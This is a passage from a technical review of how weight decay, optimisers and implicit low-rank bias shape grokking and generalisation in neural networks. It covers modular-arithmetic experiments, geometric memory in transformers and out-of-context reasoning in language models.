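At weak decay, the edge of the memorising region lies close to η = 0.00011/λ. Over a run of 24,000 updates, this gives ηλ × steps ≈ 2.6, enough to shrink a weight that does not affect the loss to about 7 per cent of its starting size. This relation suggests that one memorising network, with η = 0.87 and λ = 0.000033, would have generalised if trained for roughly 90,000 updates instead of 24,000.

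Theory supplied the shapes of the boundaries, but the data supplied their positions:

| Limit | Kind of threshold | Position | How Pracher and colleagues set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | Training-budget | η falls as λ rises | Fitted k₀, g, ay and an overall speed factor to 53 boundary points |
| Strength out of reach | Equilibrium | λ = 0.0007 | Calculated from the same fitted values |
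| Failure to fit | Equilibrium | λ = 0.00084 | Fitted to final training accuracy |
| Instability | Limit on η | η ≈ 19 at weak decay | Fitted to the observed edge |

The fitted values are hard to interpret as real kernel strengths. They imply that k had to rise by only 0.03 per cent for the network to generalise, and that k rose 25 times more slowly than the equation predicts. Pracher and colleagues did not measure k in these runs, and they treat the fitted values as effective quantities. The cut-off at λ = 0.0007 is exactly where the data used for the fit end, so it is not an independent prediction.

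The slope of the boundary is a better test. On logarithmic scales, η = constant/λ has a slope of −1. The calibrated curve has a slope of −0.90 at weak decay, while the measured boundary has a slope of −1.17. A tenfold increase in λ therefore lowered the required learning rate by a factor of about 15, compared with 8 on the curve. Better fitting cannot remove this difference, because the integral in the formula grows with λ and no fixed choice of the fitted quantities can make the slope steeper than −1. Unless the difference arose by chance because only one set of starting weights was used, something the theory holds constant must vary with λ or η.

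In the runs that succeeded, Pracher and colleagues also found that the number of updates before generalisation began, measured as 10 per cent held-out accuracy, was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). They repeated the experiment with 1,890 one-block transformers, which violate the theory's assumption about how outputs grow with weights. After 60,000 updates, the boundary again followed η = constant/λ. The number of updates needed to reach 80 per cent held-out accuracy was also proportional to 1/(ηλ), typically about 0.9/(ηλ).

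Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that linear models with fixed features have the same delay, so the timing cannot confirm that the remaining error drives feature learning. In a separate run modulo 97, they saw the kernel's wave patterns sharpen after training accuracy had levelled off. However, they had removed the kernel's overall scale, so the measurement does not track k itself.

They also tested whether giving a network useful features early would make it generalise sooner. They trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97, with the same data and starting weights within each pair. For the first 3,000 updates, an extra term in the loss pushed one network's kernel towards that of a separately trained teacher. As the theory predicts, that network generalised sooner, reaching 50 per cent held-out accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for its partner.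 But a trained teacher's kernel already contains information about the structure of the task, so the experiment does not show where those features come from in ordinary training.

### A boundary near 0.0158

In the preprint *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026), an independent researcher, looked for a numerical boundary using AdamW, with decoupled weight decay and cross-entropy loss. The main network was a four-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and 820,000 weights, trained on half the addition table modulo 97 with a learning rate of η = 0.001.

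Across 210 runs at 13 values of weight decay (λ), the chance of generalising rose from almost zero to nearly one. The midpoint of the fitted curve was λ = 0.0158 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200). Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, the time to generalise fell from 1,090 to 83 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Increasing decay 20-fold therefore cut the time 13-fold, somewhat less than if the time were proportional to 1/λ. At λ = 10, all the attention heads had identical patterns and the network failed to generalise.

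The lower boundary is best understood as a training-budget threshold. Verma's own explanation assumes that the weight norm must complete most of its fall before training ends. If T is the length of the run and the norm must complete 99 per cent of the fall, this gives

λ = 4.6/(ηκT)

Here κ is a correction factor, which Verma estimated at 18.6 from one run. With T = 20,000, the formula gives 0.0124, within the confidence interval. The agreement is loose, because requiring only 95 per cent gives 0.0081, and estimates of κ from five runs give values between 0.012 and 0.028. The formula also counts an epoch as one update, but with 4,704 training pairs in batches of 512, an epoch should contain nine or ten, which could explain much of κ.

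Verma separately fitted the time to generalise with a power law, (λ − 0.0158)^(−0.757), which becomes infinite at the boundary, λ = 0.0158. An infinite wait would indicate an equilibrium threshold, but the formula assumes the infinite wait, so the fit doesn't test for it. The 0.0158 comes from the curve fitted to all 210 runs, so it depends on how many of them generalised before training stopped. Verma did not include its uncertainty in the confidence interval for the exponent.

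The collapse at λ = 10 seems to reflect a limit on the weights at equilibrium, which longer training would not remove. According to the AdamW result that Mohamadi and colleagues used, no weight could exceed 1/λ = 0.1 in size at convergence. But that result applies to training on the whole dataset at each step, and Verma did not test whether the collapsed networks would recover.

Even for the same kind of task, 0.0158 is not a universal constant. Verma's other experiments ran for 10,000 epochs and gave different boundaries:

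| Network | Task | Boundary λ | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Four operations pooled | 0.0077 | 0.0056–0.0106 |
| Medium transformer | Four operations pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0076–0.0194 |
| Mamba | Addition | 0.0144 | 0.0106–0.0159 |
| Mamba | Multiplication | 0.0191 | 0.0169–0.0219 |
| LSTM | Addition | 0.0365 | 0.0299–0.0473 |
| Four-layer network without attention | Addition | 0.0511 | 0.0495–0.0591 |

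Mamba and LSTM read a sequence by updating a running memory. The small transformer in the first row is the same size as the main one, but its boundary is half as large and the intervals do not overlap. Verma attributes this to differences in the tasks, the tested values of λ and the training length. Values from different studies are even harder to compare. In Pracher and colleagues' experiments, summing the squared errors for the 23 answers instead of averaging them would multiply every equivalent λ by 23 without changing the solutions.

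A network that generalises within the budget can also stop generalising later. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four decay strengths. All five retained their accuracy at λ = 0.1, but only four did at λ = 0.5, three at λ = 1 and four at λ = 2.

### When the problem is too few examples

A network can also fail to generalise at every strength of weight decay because its training set is too small. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* by comparing two circuits, parts of a network that each produce the right training answers. One memorises individual examples and the other applies a general rule. The more efficient circuit is the one that needs a smaller weight norm to produce equally large scores.

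Under cross-entropy, larger scores for the right answers reduce the loss, while weight decay penalises the weights needed to produce them. Weight decay therefore favours the more efficient circuit, which produces the same scores with a smaller penalty. A memorising circuit needs more weights as the number of examples grows, so its efficiency falls. A circuit that implements the general rule works equally well for any number of examples, so its efficiency stays about the same. At the critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient. Below that size, the memorising circuit is more efficient, so the network memorises even with unlimited training.

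This is an equilibrium threshold in the number of examples rather than in λ. Changing λ changes the weight decay penalty on both circuits together, so Varma and colleagues predicted that the critical size would not depend on λ, and their experiments supported this. Morwani and colleagues' comparison of lookup and Fourier networks is one such calculation.

Varma and colleagues tested the idea by training a network until it generalised, then continuing training on a smaller dataset. When that dataset was below the critical size, held-out accuracy fell again, which they called "ungrokking". Too few training steps cannot explain this drop, because the network had already generalised. Near the critical size, some networks generalised late and only partially.

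The failures that Nanda and colleagues reported on small training sets are harder to classify, because the networks may have had too few examples or too little training time.

### A survival threshold for neurons

The size of a neuron's starting weights also matters. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived an approximate threshold for individual neurons in a two-layer network that learns modular addition. At the start of training, the strength of a frequency in each of a neuron's three sets of weights grows with the product of its strengths in the other two. If all three have strength m and their phases are aligned, then

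dm/dt = Cm² − λm

A frequency grows if its strength m is above λ/C and decays if m is below it, where λ is the weight decay coefficient and C is a constant that depends on the data and the activation function. Deep linear networks can get stuck at zero in the same way. Starting strengths vary at random, so stronger weight decay leaves fewer neurons and frequencies that can grow.

For a given set of starting weights, this counts as an equilibrium threshold, because longer training does not bring back a frequency that has decayed. The derivation assumes small weights and training on the full, correctly labelled table. It predicts which frequencies begin to grow, but not whether the trained network generalises.

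Wang and colleagues compared four decay strengths in networks trained on 80 per cent of the table, with random labels for a tenth of the training pairs:

| λ | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fitted | Fitted | Failed |
| 0.0001 | Fitted | Fitted | Nearly all correct |
| 0.0005 | Fitted | Ignored | Correct |
| 0.001 | Failed | Failed | Failed |

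The change between 0.0001 and 0.0005 resembles one in denoising autoencoders, where some strengths of weight decay prevent the network from memorising single images but leave shared features in place. Both this change and the failure at 0.001 look like equilibrium thresholds. The difference between 0 and 0.0001 could instead depend on the length of training, since a very small positive λ would take a long time to have an effect.

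### Does it matter when weight decay acts?

All these thresholds are for a λ that stays constant during training. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, argues that on some tasks the timing of weight decay matters more than the total amount. Ali's task uses eight symbols, each standing for a random rearrangement of 16 items. Given an item and two symbols, a small transformer must apply both rearrangements in order. Ali trained it on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols and tested it on the other 19.

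Ali trained all the networks for 20,000 steps and, in runs with weight decay, chose λ so that λ times the number of steps with decay was 20. Constant decay gave a test accuracy of 91 per cent. Decay for only the first 5,000 steps gave 15 per cent, the same as no decay. Applying it only during steps 5,000–10,000 gave 93 per cent, and applying it only during the last 5,000 steps gave 74 per cent. Most results are averages over three runs. They do not show what accuracy the networks would reach with unlimited training.

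Ali explains the difference with a simplified model in which memorisation develops faster than the general rule. Very early decay shrinks both equally, while later decay can remove memorised answers and let the rule replace them. The window also depended on the scale of the starting weights. In a separate test with 12 runs at each scale, all generalised well at 1.1, but only eight exceeded 50 per cent accuracy at 0.5.

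Some results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Starting the 5,000-step window 400 steps later raised accuracy from 15 to 93 per cent, although the two windows share 4,600 steps. If decay has no effect in the first few hundred steps, the earlier window should still have benefited from the remaining steps. The total decay is also surprisingly small. With η = 0.003, the published update rule would shrink a weight that doesn't affect the loss by only about 6 per cent over the window. Pracher and colleagues' networks needed far more shrinkage before they generalised. Either a very small change in the weights has a large effect on this task, or the code applied stronger decay than the published rule.

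In modular arithmetic, however, Ali found that networks generalised about five times faster with well-tuned constant decay than with decay limited to a window.

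## Can networks learn simple representations without weight decay?

Networks can learn simple representations without weight decay, though they usually do so with some other help, such as a trained teacher, small starting weights or a different penalty. A linear model that starts from zero finds the smallest fitting solution by itself, and many of Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised with dropout instead of weight decay. Some recent studies argue that neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm is fundamental to grokking.

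### Generalising while the weights grow

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) make this argument in *When Data Falls Short*, based on experiments with modular addition and subtraction. They first trained a one-layer transformer on 35 per cent of the table modulo 113 until it generalised. They then used it as the teacher for a second network, the student, which had to learn the table modulo 107. In this method, called knowledge distillation, the student's loss combines the usual cross-entropy with a term that penalises differences from the teacher's output probabilities. The two tables have different answers for many pairs, so the student matched the teacher's outputs at the operator symbol rather than at the position where the network gives its answer.

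The table compares students with networks that learned the table modulo 107 without a teacher. All used η = 0.001.

| Share of the table | Teacher | AdamW, λ = 1 | Adam, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | Generalised late | Failed within 15,000 steps |
| 30% | Yes | Generalised sooner | Generalised sooner |
| 20% | No | Failed within 30,000 steps | Failed within 30,000 steps |
| 20% | Yes | Generalised | Generalised, but less well |

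The weight norm of the students trained without weight decay rose throughout training, so generalisation does not require a falling norm.

The case against weight decay itself is weaker, because no network generalised without either decay or a teacher. The teacher had already learned the structure of a closely related task, and if it needed weight decay to do so, the students may have benefited indirectly from that decay. The runs without decay may also have failed because they were too short, since Power and colleagues' network without decay needed far more than 15,000 steps to generalise.

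### Why a growing norm does not settle the matter

Cross-entropy can favour the same solutions as weight decay while the weights grow. Suppose the model from the 1 + 1 = 2 example has to classify instead. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its only training example has inputs (1, 1), and the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−(w₁ + w₂)))

The loss keeps falling as the score rises, so both weights grow forever. They grow by the same amount, so if they start at (−1, 1), the difference between them stays at 2. But this difference matters less and less as the weights grow. Under gradient flow without weight decay, the model passes through these points:

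| Time | Weights | Norm | Score divided by norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| 11,000 | (4, 6) | 7.2 | 1.387 |
| 240 million | (9, 11) | 14.2 | 1.407 |

The last column is the margin relative to the norm. It reaches its maximum of √2 ≈ 1.414 only when the weights are equal. The model therefore approaches the direction that weight decay would favour, although its norm keeps rising. Training with decay gets there much faster. At λ = 0.01, the difference between the weights falls below 0.0001 by time 1,000.

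Cross-entropy is known to maximise margins in some classification settings, as Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues note in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026). Morwani and colleagues proved that the networks with the largest margin for their norm compute modular addition with Fourier features, so training without weight decay could in principle approach the same solution.

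To test this, researchers would have to measure the margin relative to the norm. Singh and colleagues report only the norm. They present its growth as evidence against Varma and colleagues' account, in which the network ends up using the general rule because it produces equally large scores with smaller weights. But a network can use its weights more efficiently and still have a larger norm if its scores have also grown. The margin explanation is also uncertain for the students, because matching a teacher's probabilities doesn't reward ever larger scores.

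Very large scores also cause rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(−z) rounds to 1 once z exceeds about 16.6. A direct calculation then gives the right answer a probability of 1, so the gradient is zero. In the example, training would stop near (7.3, 9.3), with the weights still unequal. Weight decay can prevent this by keeping the scores small. Singh and colleagues cite Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues' *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) to support the view that weight decay mainly limits such errors.

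They also adopt a remedy from that paper called StableMax. Softmax, the usual way to turn scores into probabilities, raises e to the power of each score x and divides each result by the total. StableMax replaces e^x with x + 1 for positive scores and with 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With scores of 20 and 0, softmax makes the first answer 485 million times as likely as the second, while StableMax makes it 21 times as likely. With StableMax and weight decay, the networks generalised after about 6,000 steps, compared with on the order of 10,000 in earlier work. But the runs with neither a teacher nor weight decay also used StableMax and still failed to generalise within 15,000 steps, so avoiding rounding errors was not enough in that set-up.

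### Other penalties can produce the same delay

Any weak penalty can slowly move a network along the set of fitting solutions. An L1 penalty, for example, adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. If the original 1 + 1 = 2 model starts from (−2, 2), it first fits its example near (−1, 3). The L1 penalty then moves the weights along the line of fitting solutions at a speed of λ until they reach about (0, 2). They stop there because the sum of absolute values is 2 everywhere between (0, 2) and (2, 0).

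If the true rule is "double the second number", the model generalises at this point, long after fitting its example. Continued weight decay would move the weights to (1, 1), so a small L2 norm is not a sign of the right solution here.

Networks can also generalise late under penalties on singular values. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss et al., 2024) penalised the entropy of each weight matrix's singular values. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong et al., 2026) reports that this penalty induced grokking.

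### When a layer ignores the size of its weights

A penalty on singular values can work where ordinary weight decay has no direct effect. Many transformers normalise queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares, so that only their directions matter. Multiplying the whole query or key matrix by a positive number then doesn't change the output. Li (2026) studied how the two penalties affect such a matrix in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*.

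Let W be the matrix and L(W) the loss. If L(cW) = L(W) for every positive c, differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

Tr(Wᵀ∇L) = 0

The loss gradient is therefore perpendicular to W and, for very small steps, can change the direction of W but not its norm. Weight decay points along W, so it changes only the norm. In terms of the singular value decomposition W = USVᵀ, one step of decay gives

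(1 − ηλ)W = U[(1 − ηλ)S]Vᵀ

Every singular value shrinks by the same fraction. Their ratios stay the same, and so does the effective rank.

Normalising the queries and keys removes the low-rank preference that weight decay otherwise creates in attention. Without normalisation, decay on the query and key matrices acts like a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. With normalisation, either matrix can shrink towards zero without changing the network's function, so these matrices add nothing to the function's representation cost.

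A nuclear-norm penalty on W itself still has an effect. If W changes by a small matrix dW, each singular value changes by uᵀ(dW)v, where u and v are its singular vectors. Adding these changes gives

d‖W‖∗ = Tr(Uᵀ dW V) = Tr((UVᵀ)ᵀ dW)

The gradient of the nuclear norm is therefore UVᵀ when W has full rank, and a step against it gives

W − ηλUVᵀ = U(S − ηλI)Vᵀ

This subtracts the same amount from every singular value. For the matrix with singular values 3 and 1, weight decay might reduce them to 2.7 and 0.9, which keeps their ratio at 3. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 2.8 and 0.8, with a ratio of 3.5. Once the subtractions add up to 1, the smaller singular value reaches 0, which removes the weaker direction.

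Li calls the method Low-Rank Decay. The method approximates UVᵀ by repeated matrix multiplication to avoid computing a decomposition at every training step. It also multiplies the decay term by the Frobenius norm of W divided by that of UVᵀ, so that the term shrinks as W does.

Ordinary decay can still affect such layers indirectly by shrinking W. Halving W doubles the loss gradient, because the same change in W now turns its direction twice as far. Under plain gradient descent, the step is then twice as large and the matrix half the size, so W's direction changes about four times as much. Li therefore claims only that weight decay does not directly favour simpler functions in these layers, not that it is useless there.

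The experiments trained a two-layer transformer with normalised queries and keys on addition modulo 97. With 40 per cent of the addition table used for training, Low-Rank Decay brought test accuracy above 95 per cent within 3,000 steps, while ordinary decay left it below 50 per cent. The stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps under Low-Rank Decay, but stayed near 25 under ordinary decay. Across 11 training fractions and six decay strengths, Low-Rank Decay succeeded in more combinations than ordinary decay, especially those with 40 to 60 per cent of the table used for training.

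The comparison may understate how well ordinary decay works. The strongest setting tested was λ = 0.05, a twentieth of the λ = 1 that Power, Nanda and their colleagues used. Each run also had a fixed number of steps, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with stronger decay or more steps. Low-Rank Decay also acted on the matrices outside attention, so the experiment does not isolate layers whose output doesn't depend on the size of their weights.

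Li calls the study a preliminary draft and acknowledges that it does not show that the fall in rank caused generalisation. The study does not report results across several random seeds, and some runs were unstable, with sudden swings in rank and gradient size.

### Holding the norm fixed

Truong and colleagues tried to separate the norm of the weights from the number of directions in the representation. To measure how evenly the activations just before the output layer spread across directions, they applied the entropy formula used in effective rank to the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. They then divided the entropy by its maximum, ln d, where d is the number of dimensions. The result, H, is 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. The effective rank is d^H.

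They trained one-layer transformers on 20 per cent of the addition table modulo 97, using AdamW with λ = 1. All ten networks generalised, although Singh and colleagues treat 25 per cent as the critical size for this kind of task. On average, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to 0.61 when the networks generalised, or from about 44 effective directions to 19, out of 128. The weight norm rose and then levelled off, so a rising norm is compatible with generalisation even when weight decay is strong.

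They mixed 90 per cent of each example's activations with 10 per cent of another's from the same batch to keep the representation spread out. In another set of runs, they added norm control, rescaling the weights so that their norm followed its usual course despite the mixing.

| Condition | Networks that generalised | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
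| Mixing with norm control | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

Mixing made generalisation happen later even when the norm changed as usual, so the norm alone does not determine the timing. Truong and colleagues conclude that the concentration of the representation is the main driver.

That conclusion is less secure, because mixing does not directly spread out the activations. If the paired examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the covariance matrix by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and leaves H unchanged. Any change in H must come from how the network responds to training on mixed activations, and mixing could also delay generalisation in other ways. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects are possible. Controlling the norm also lengthened the delay, which suggests that either the norm or the rescaling mattered too.

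They report that H falls below a threshold of 0.609 before every network generalises, but some networks generalised before H had fallen that far. The threshold is the average value of H at the moment of generalisation, and individual networks ranged from 0.584 to 0.654.

A concentrated representation is not enough for generalisation either. In a network without attention trained on addition modulo 41, H fell to 0.15, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The few remaining directions did not match the Fourier features of the task. Truong and colleagues suggest that attention makes these features easier to learn. But networks without attention have learned modular addition in many other studies, including those of Morwani, Pracher and their colleagues, so the failure may depend more on the details of this network's training than on its lack of attention.

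### Architecture and optimiser

A network's architecture can change how soon it generalises, even when weight decay stays the same. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) added layer normalisation at different points in Nanda and colleagues' set-up. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes most information about the vector's size.

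Normalising the input to the hidden ReLU layer led to the fastest generalisation. Normalising all the inputs to attention helped only slightly, because it combined two opposite effects. Normalising only the vectors that determine what information attention passes on made generalisation much faster, but normalising only those that determine how much weight each token gets prevented the network from generalising within 10,000 epochs. Whenever layer normalisation sped up generalisation, the embeddings still developed clear Fourier waves.

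Normalisation seems to help by blocking a way to memorise. Singh, Misra and Orvieto trained a network without normalisation and measured its training loss after scaling the vectors entering the hidden layer to the same length. This raised the loss sharply while the network was memorising. The increase shrank as the network began to generalise, so the memorised solution relied more on vector length than the general one did.

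They also found that raising either η or λ alone made networks generalise sooner. The optimiser can complicate other tests of what causes grokking. For example, some experiments multiply a network's output by a constant α to control how much its features change. With squared error and plain gradient descent, the gradient grows roughly as α², so researchers divide η by α² to keep the steps comparable. Adam already corrects for the size of the gradient, so dividing η by α² makes its steps far too small. At α = 10, the steps become 100 times smaller, and AdamW's decay per step becomes 100 times weaker because AdamW multiplies λ by η.

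Larger values of α delayed generalisation when η was adjusted, but smaller values delayed it when η was fixed. A delay under one of these settings is therefore not enough to show that the network's features stayed fixed. The experiments show that architecture affects the speed of generalisation, but they do not show that weight decay is unnecessary, because the set-up included it.

### Facts arranged in space

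Regular embeddings can also form when a network memorises facts that follow no general rule. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers on the connections in a large graph, in which thousands of separate paths led away from a central node, the root. Their largest graphs had 10,000 paths of up to 10 nodes each. In some training examples, the transformer had to predict a neighbour of a given node. In others, it was given the last node of a path and had to predict the whole path, starting from the root.

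The first node after the root is the hardest to predict, because the network has to identify which of the 10,000 paths leads to the given end. If it stored the connections as separate facts, it would have to trace the path back one connection at a time within a single prediction. The researchers trained the network on 75 per cent of the paths and tested it on the rest. It had seen the individual connections in the test paths, but not the full paths. Even when path training rewarded only that first node, accuracy on the unseen paths reached 100 per cent for some graphs.

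This was possible because nodes on the same path had similar embeddings, so the network could choose the root's neighbour most similar to the end of the path. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this arrangement geometric memory, in contrast to associative memory, which gives every node an unrelated embedding and stores the connections in a separate matrix. They tested several explanations for why networks learn the geometric arrangement instead.

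The same geometric arrangement appeared in networks trained only on single connections, so path-finding practice was not necessary. The networks also had the capacity to store the connections as a list. Small networks with frozen random embeddings still learned every connection when only the matrix between the embeddings was trained. The list was also quicker to learn, taking two steps of gradient descent in sufficiently wide networks, while the geometric arrangement took 100 or more.

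A preference for compact solutions doesn't obviously explain the result either. For graphs with about as many connections as nodes, Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate that the list takes at most about twice as many bits as the geometric arrangement, or has at most about √2 times its norm. Their estimate leaves out the weights in the list's embeddings, but including them makes little difference in a simple case, a ring of 15 nodes with one matrix between identical input and output embeddings. If each neighbour's score must exceed every other node's by 1, ignoring a node's score for itself, the smallest sum of squared weights is about 34 for a list with perpendicular embeddings and about 37 for an evenly spaced circle. The L2 penalty would slightly favour the list over this circle, though other arrangements could have a lower penalty than either.

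### How a circle can form without a penalty

To find out where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the middle layers. The score for two nodes is then just the dot product of their embeddings. Let V be the embedding matrix, P the matrix of probabilities the model assigns to each possible neighbour, and N the matrix of correct probabilities. One step of gradient descent on cross-entropy is

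V ← V + ηCV, where C = (N − P) + (N − P)ᵀ

If the starting embeddings are large and nearly perpendicular, each node gives almost all its probability to itself, so P is close to the identity matrix. On a ring of 15 nodes, the eigenvectors of C are then cosine and sine waves around the ring, with eigenvalues

2cos(2πk/15) − 2

for frequency k. This is −0.17 at k = 1 and −3.96 at k = 7. The fastest wave therefore shrinks about 23 times as quickly as the slowest, although no penalty acts on the weights. As the embeddings change, so does P, and the eigenvalue of the slowest wave rises to zero before the others do. That wave stops shrinking while the rest continue to fade. The remaining cosine and sine place the nodes on a circle.

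In the experiments, this happened with 100-dimensional embeddings and no weight decay, so neither a narrow layer nor a penalty forced the low rank. The same reasoning applies to other graphs, where the slowest patterns describe the graph's overall shape. The argument is only partly proved and assumes that the eigenvectors hardly change during training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether a preference for large margins could describe the solution this model reaches. On some graphs, very long training might make all the embeddings the same.

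The account does not explain why deeper networks learn the geometric arrangement rather than a list, because the model without middle layers cannot store an ordinary list. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave that question open, but suggest that the answer might involve another measure of complexity, such as how flat the loss is around a solution, or a known tendency of training to reduce rank. Training might also favor score matrices with a low nuclear norm. The training data specify every connection, so there are no missing entries to fill in, but cross-entropy does not fix the exact scores, so many score matrices fit the same connections.

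Whether weight decay mattered depended on the starting weights. The large transformers used weak decay (λ = 0.01). Small networks trained on the ring without decay or dropout still formed the geometric arrangement when their starting embeddings had a standard deviation of 0.02. With a standard deviation of 1 and η = 0.0001, they stored a list instead. In the second case, adding weight decay with λ = 10 produced a geometric arrangement, as did raising η to 0.1 without decay.

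## Does the same bias act beyond modular arithmetic, including in language models?

The preference for a small nuclear norm also appears outside modular arithmetic. In a small attention model that learns facts about people, this preference leads the model to apply associations it learned from some people to others for whom it never saw them. In language and vision transformers, stronger weight decay lowers the rank of the attention matrices. It is less clear whether the lower rank is useful, because weight decay also changes how fast a language model learns.

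### Extending an association to new people

Suppose a language model learns from new training text that several people who live in Paris also speak French, and that Alice lives in Paris. If it then concludes that Alice speaks French, which no training example stated, researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Generalization or Hallucination?* with a task simple enough to analyse mathematically.

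Every person in the task has a city and a language, and people with the same city have the same language. The training data contain everyone's city but only some people's language. The model is tested on the languages of the remaining people, called the test people below.

The model is a single attention layer. To score a possible answer, it adds an entry for the person and an entry for the relation, "lives in" or "speaks". These entries come from the product of a value matrix, which determines what attention takes from each token, and an output matrix, which turns this into scores. There is no nonlinearity between the two, so a single merged matrix can represent the same functions.

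Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 people and 20 city–language pairs. For each pair, the training data gave one person's language and left out the language of three others. Both versions reached zero training loss, but only the one with separate matrices also reached zero test loss. In the merged matrix, the entries linking the people whose language was left out to languages stayed at zero.

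The missing-entry example explains the difference. Take one city and its language, and let the columns of a small table stand for a person whose language is in the training data and a test person:

[[1, 1], [1, x]]

The first row holds their scores for the city, and the second row holds their scores for the language. The training data do not determine x. As before, minimizing the Frobenius norm gives x = 0, and minimizing the nuclear norm gives x = 1.

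With m people in the first group and n test people, the table has m copies of the first column and n copies of the second. It has the same singular values as

[[√m, √n], [√m, x√n]]

For a two-by-two matrix, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the size of the determinant. Here that is

2m + n + nx² + 2√(mn)|1 − x|

For x below 1, the derivative is 2nx − 2√(mn), so the minimum is at x = √(m/n), or at x = 1 if m is at least n. With one person in the first group and three test people, x is 0.58. The correct language therefore gets a weaker score for test people, but it still scores higher than the other languages.

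This simplified calculation matches the general bound that Huang and colleagues proved. Among solutions that give every training answer a margin of at least 1 over the wrong answers, the one with the smallest nuclear norm gives every test answer a margin of at least √(m/n), capped at 1. One complete example per pair is therefore enough for a positive margin, although the margin shrinks as the number of test people grows. For the merged matrix, the margin over the other languages is exactly zero.

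These results assume fixed attention weights. For the merged model, Huang and colleagues also proved a version with trainable attention. If training starts from equal weights, the model gives every language the same probability for a test person throughout training, so with 20 languages its test loss never falls below ln 20, or about 3.0. They have no matching result for separate matrices with trainable attention. Theoretical work often merges the two matrices for convenience, but Huang and colleagues warn that merging them can change what the model learns, even though it does not change what the model can represent.

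### True and false associations

The nuclear norm depends on which facts occur together in training, not on why they do. If the people from Paris in the training data speak French, the preference leads the model to predict correctly that Alice does too. If those people also happen to program in Java, the same preference leads the model to predict that she programs in Java. Huang and colleagues argue that this mechanism produces both useful generalisation and some of the false statements known as hallucinations.

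The researchers looked for both in five language models with seven to nine billion parameters. They used 100 invented names and five pairs of facts for each kind of association. Each pair applied to 20 names, and the training data included the second fact for only four of them. For the other 16, they ranked the expected answer among ten candidates by probability, with 0 as the most probable. The table gives the average rank.

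| Model | City, true language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Five of the ten candidates are answers of the right type, such as colours, so a model that knew only the type would average a rank of 2. Most of the results for arbitrary associations are better than that, some by a wide margin, but a few are the same or worse. The results also somewhat overstate how well the models do, because the researchers tried six learning rates for each model and association and reported the one with the best test rank.

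The near-perfect results for true languages are less informative about the mechanism, because the models had probably already learned before the experiment that people in Paris tend to speak French and did not have to learn it from four examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that this earlier learning made the true associations easier to learn.

A further test used 500 real people from a question-answering dataset and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. The average rank of the expected sport ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for a random choice among the ten sports.

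The experiments with large models do not identify the cause of this behaviour, because all five models have separate output and value matrices, along with many other layers, and none was compared with a version that merges the two matrices.

### Gradient descent can supply the bias without weight decay

The theorem about separate matrices concerns gradient descent with small steps on cross-entropy, without weight decay. As in the two-weight classifier whose norm rose forever, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training answer a margin of at least 1. For two separate matrices, this again means a small nuclear norm for their product.

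So gradient descent alone can produce the bias in this task. Weight decay on both matrices would favour the same kind of solution and might reach it sooner. The experiments do not separate the two effects, because Huang and colleagues trained their models with AdamW and do not report the decay strength. The theory also has a gap, because the margin of √(m/n) applies to the best solution of the problem with separate matrices, and a stationary point of that problem need not be the best solution.

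### Attention in language and vision transformers

Kobayashi and colleagues tested directly whether weight decay lowers rank in attention. They measured the rank of the product of the query and key matrices, which determines the attention weights, and of the product of the value and output matrices. Their measure of rank is the fraction of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95 per cent of the sum of all singular values. For 64 equal singular values, this fraction is 61/64, or 0.95. If one of the 64 makes up 95 per cent of the sum, it is 1/64, or 0.02.

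They varied λ for the attention matrices and kept it fixed elsewhere. Their smallest experiment used a two-layer transformer that reads 20 pairs of tokens, sees the first token of one pair again and must recall its partner. Stronger decay led to lower rank. It also balanced the factors sooner, although the optimiser was AdamW, which the proof of exponential balancing does not cover.

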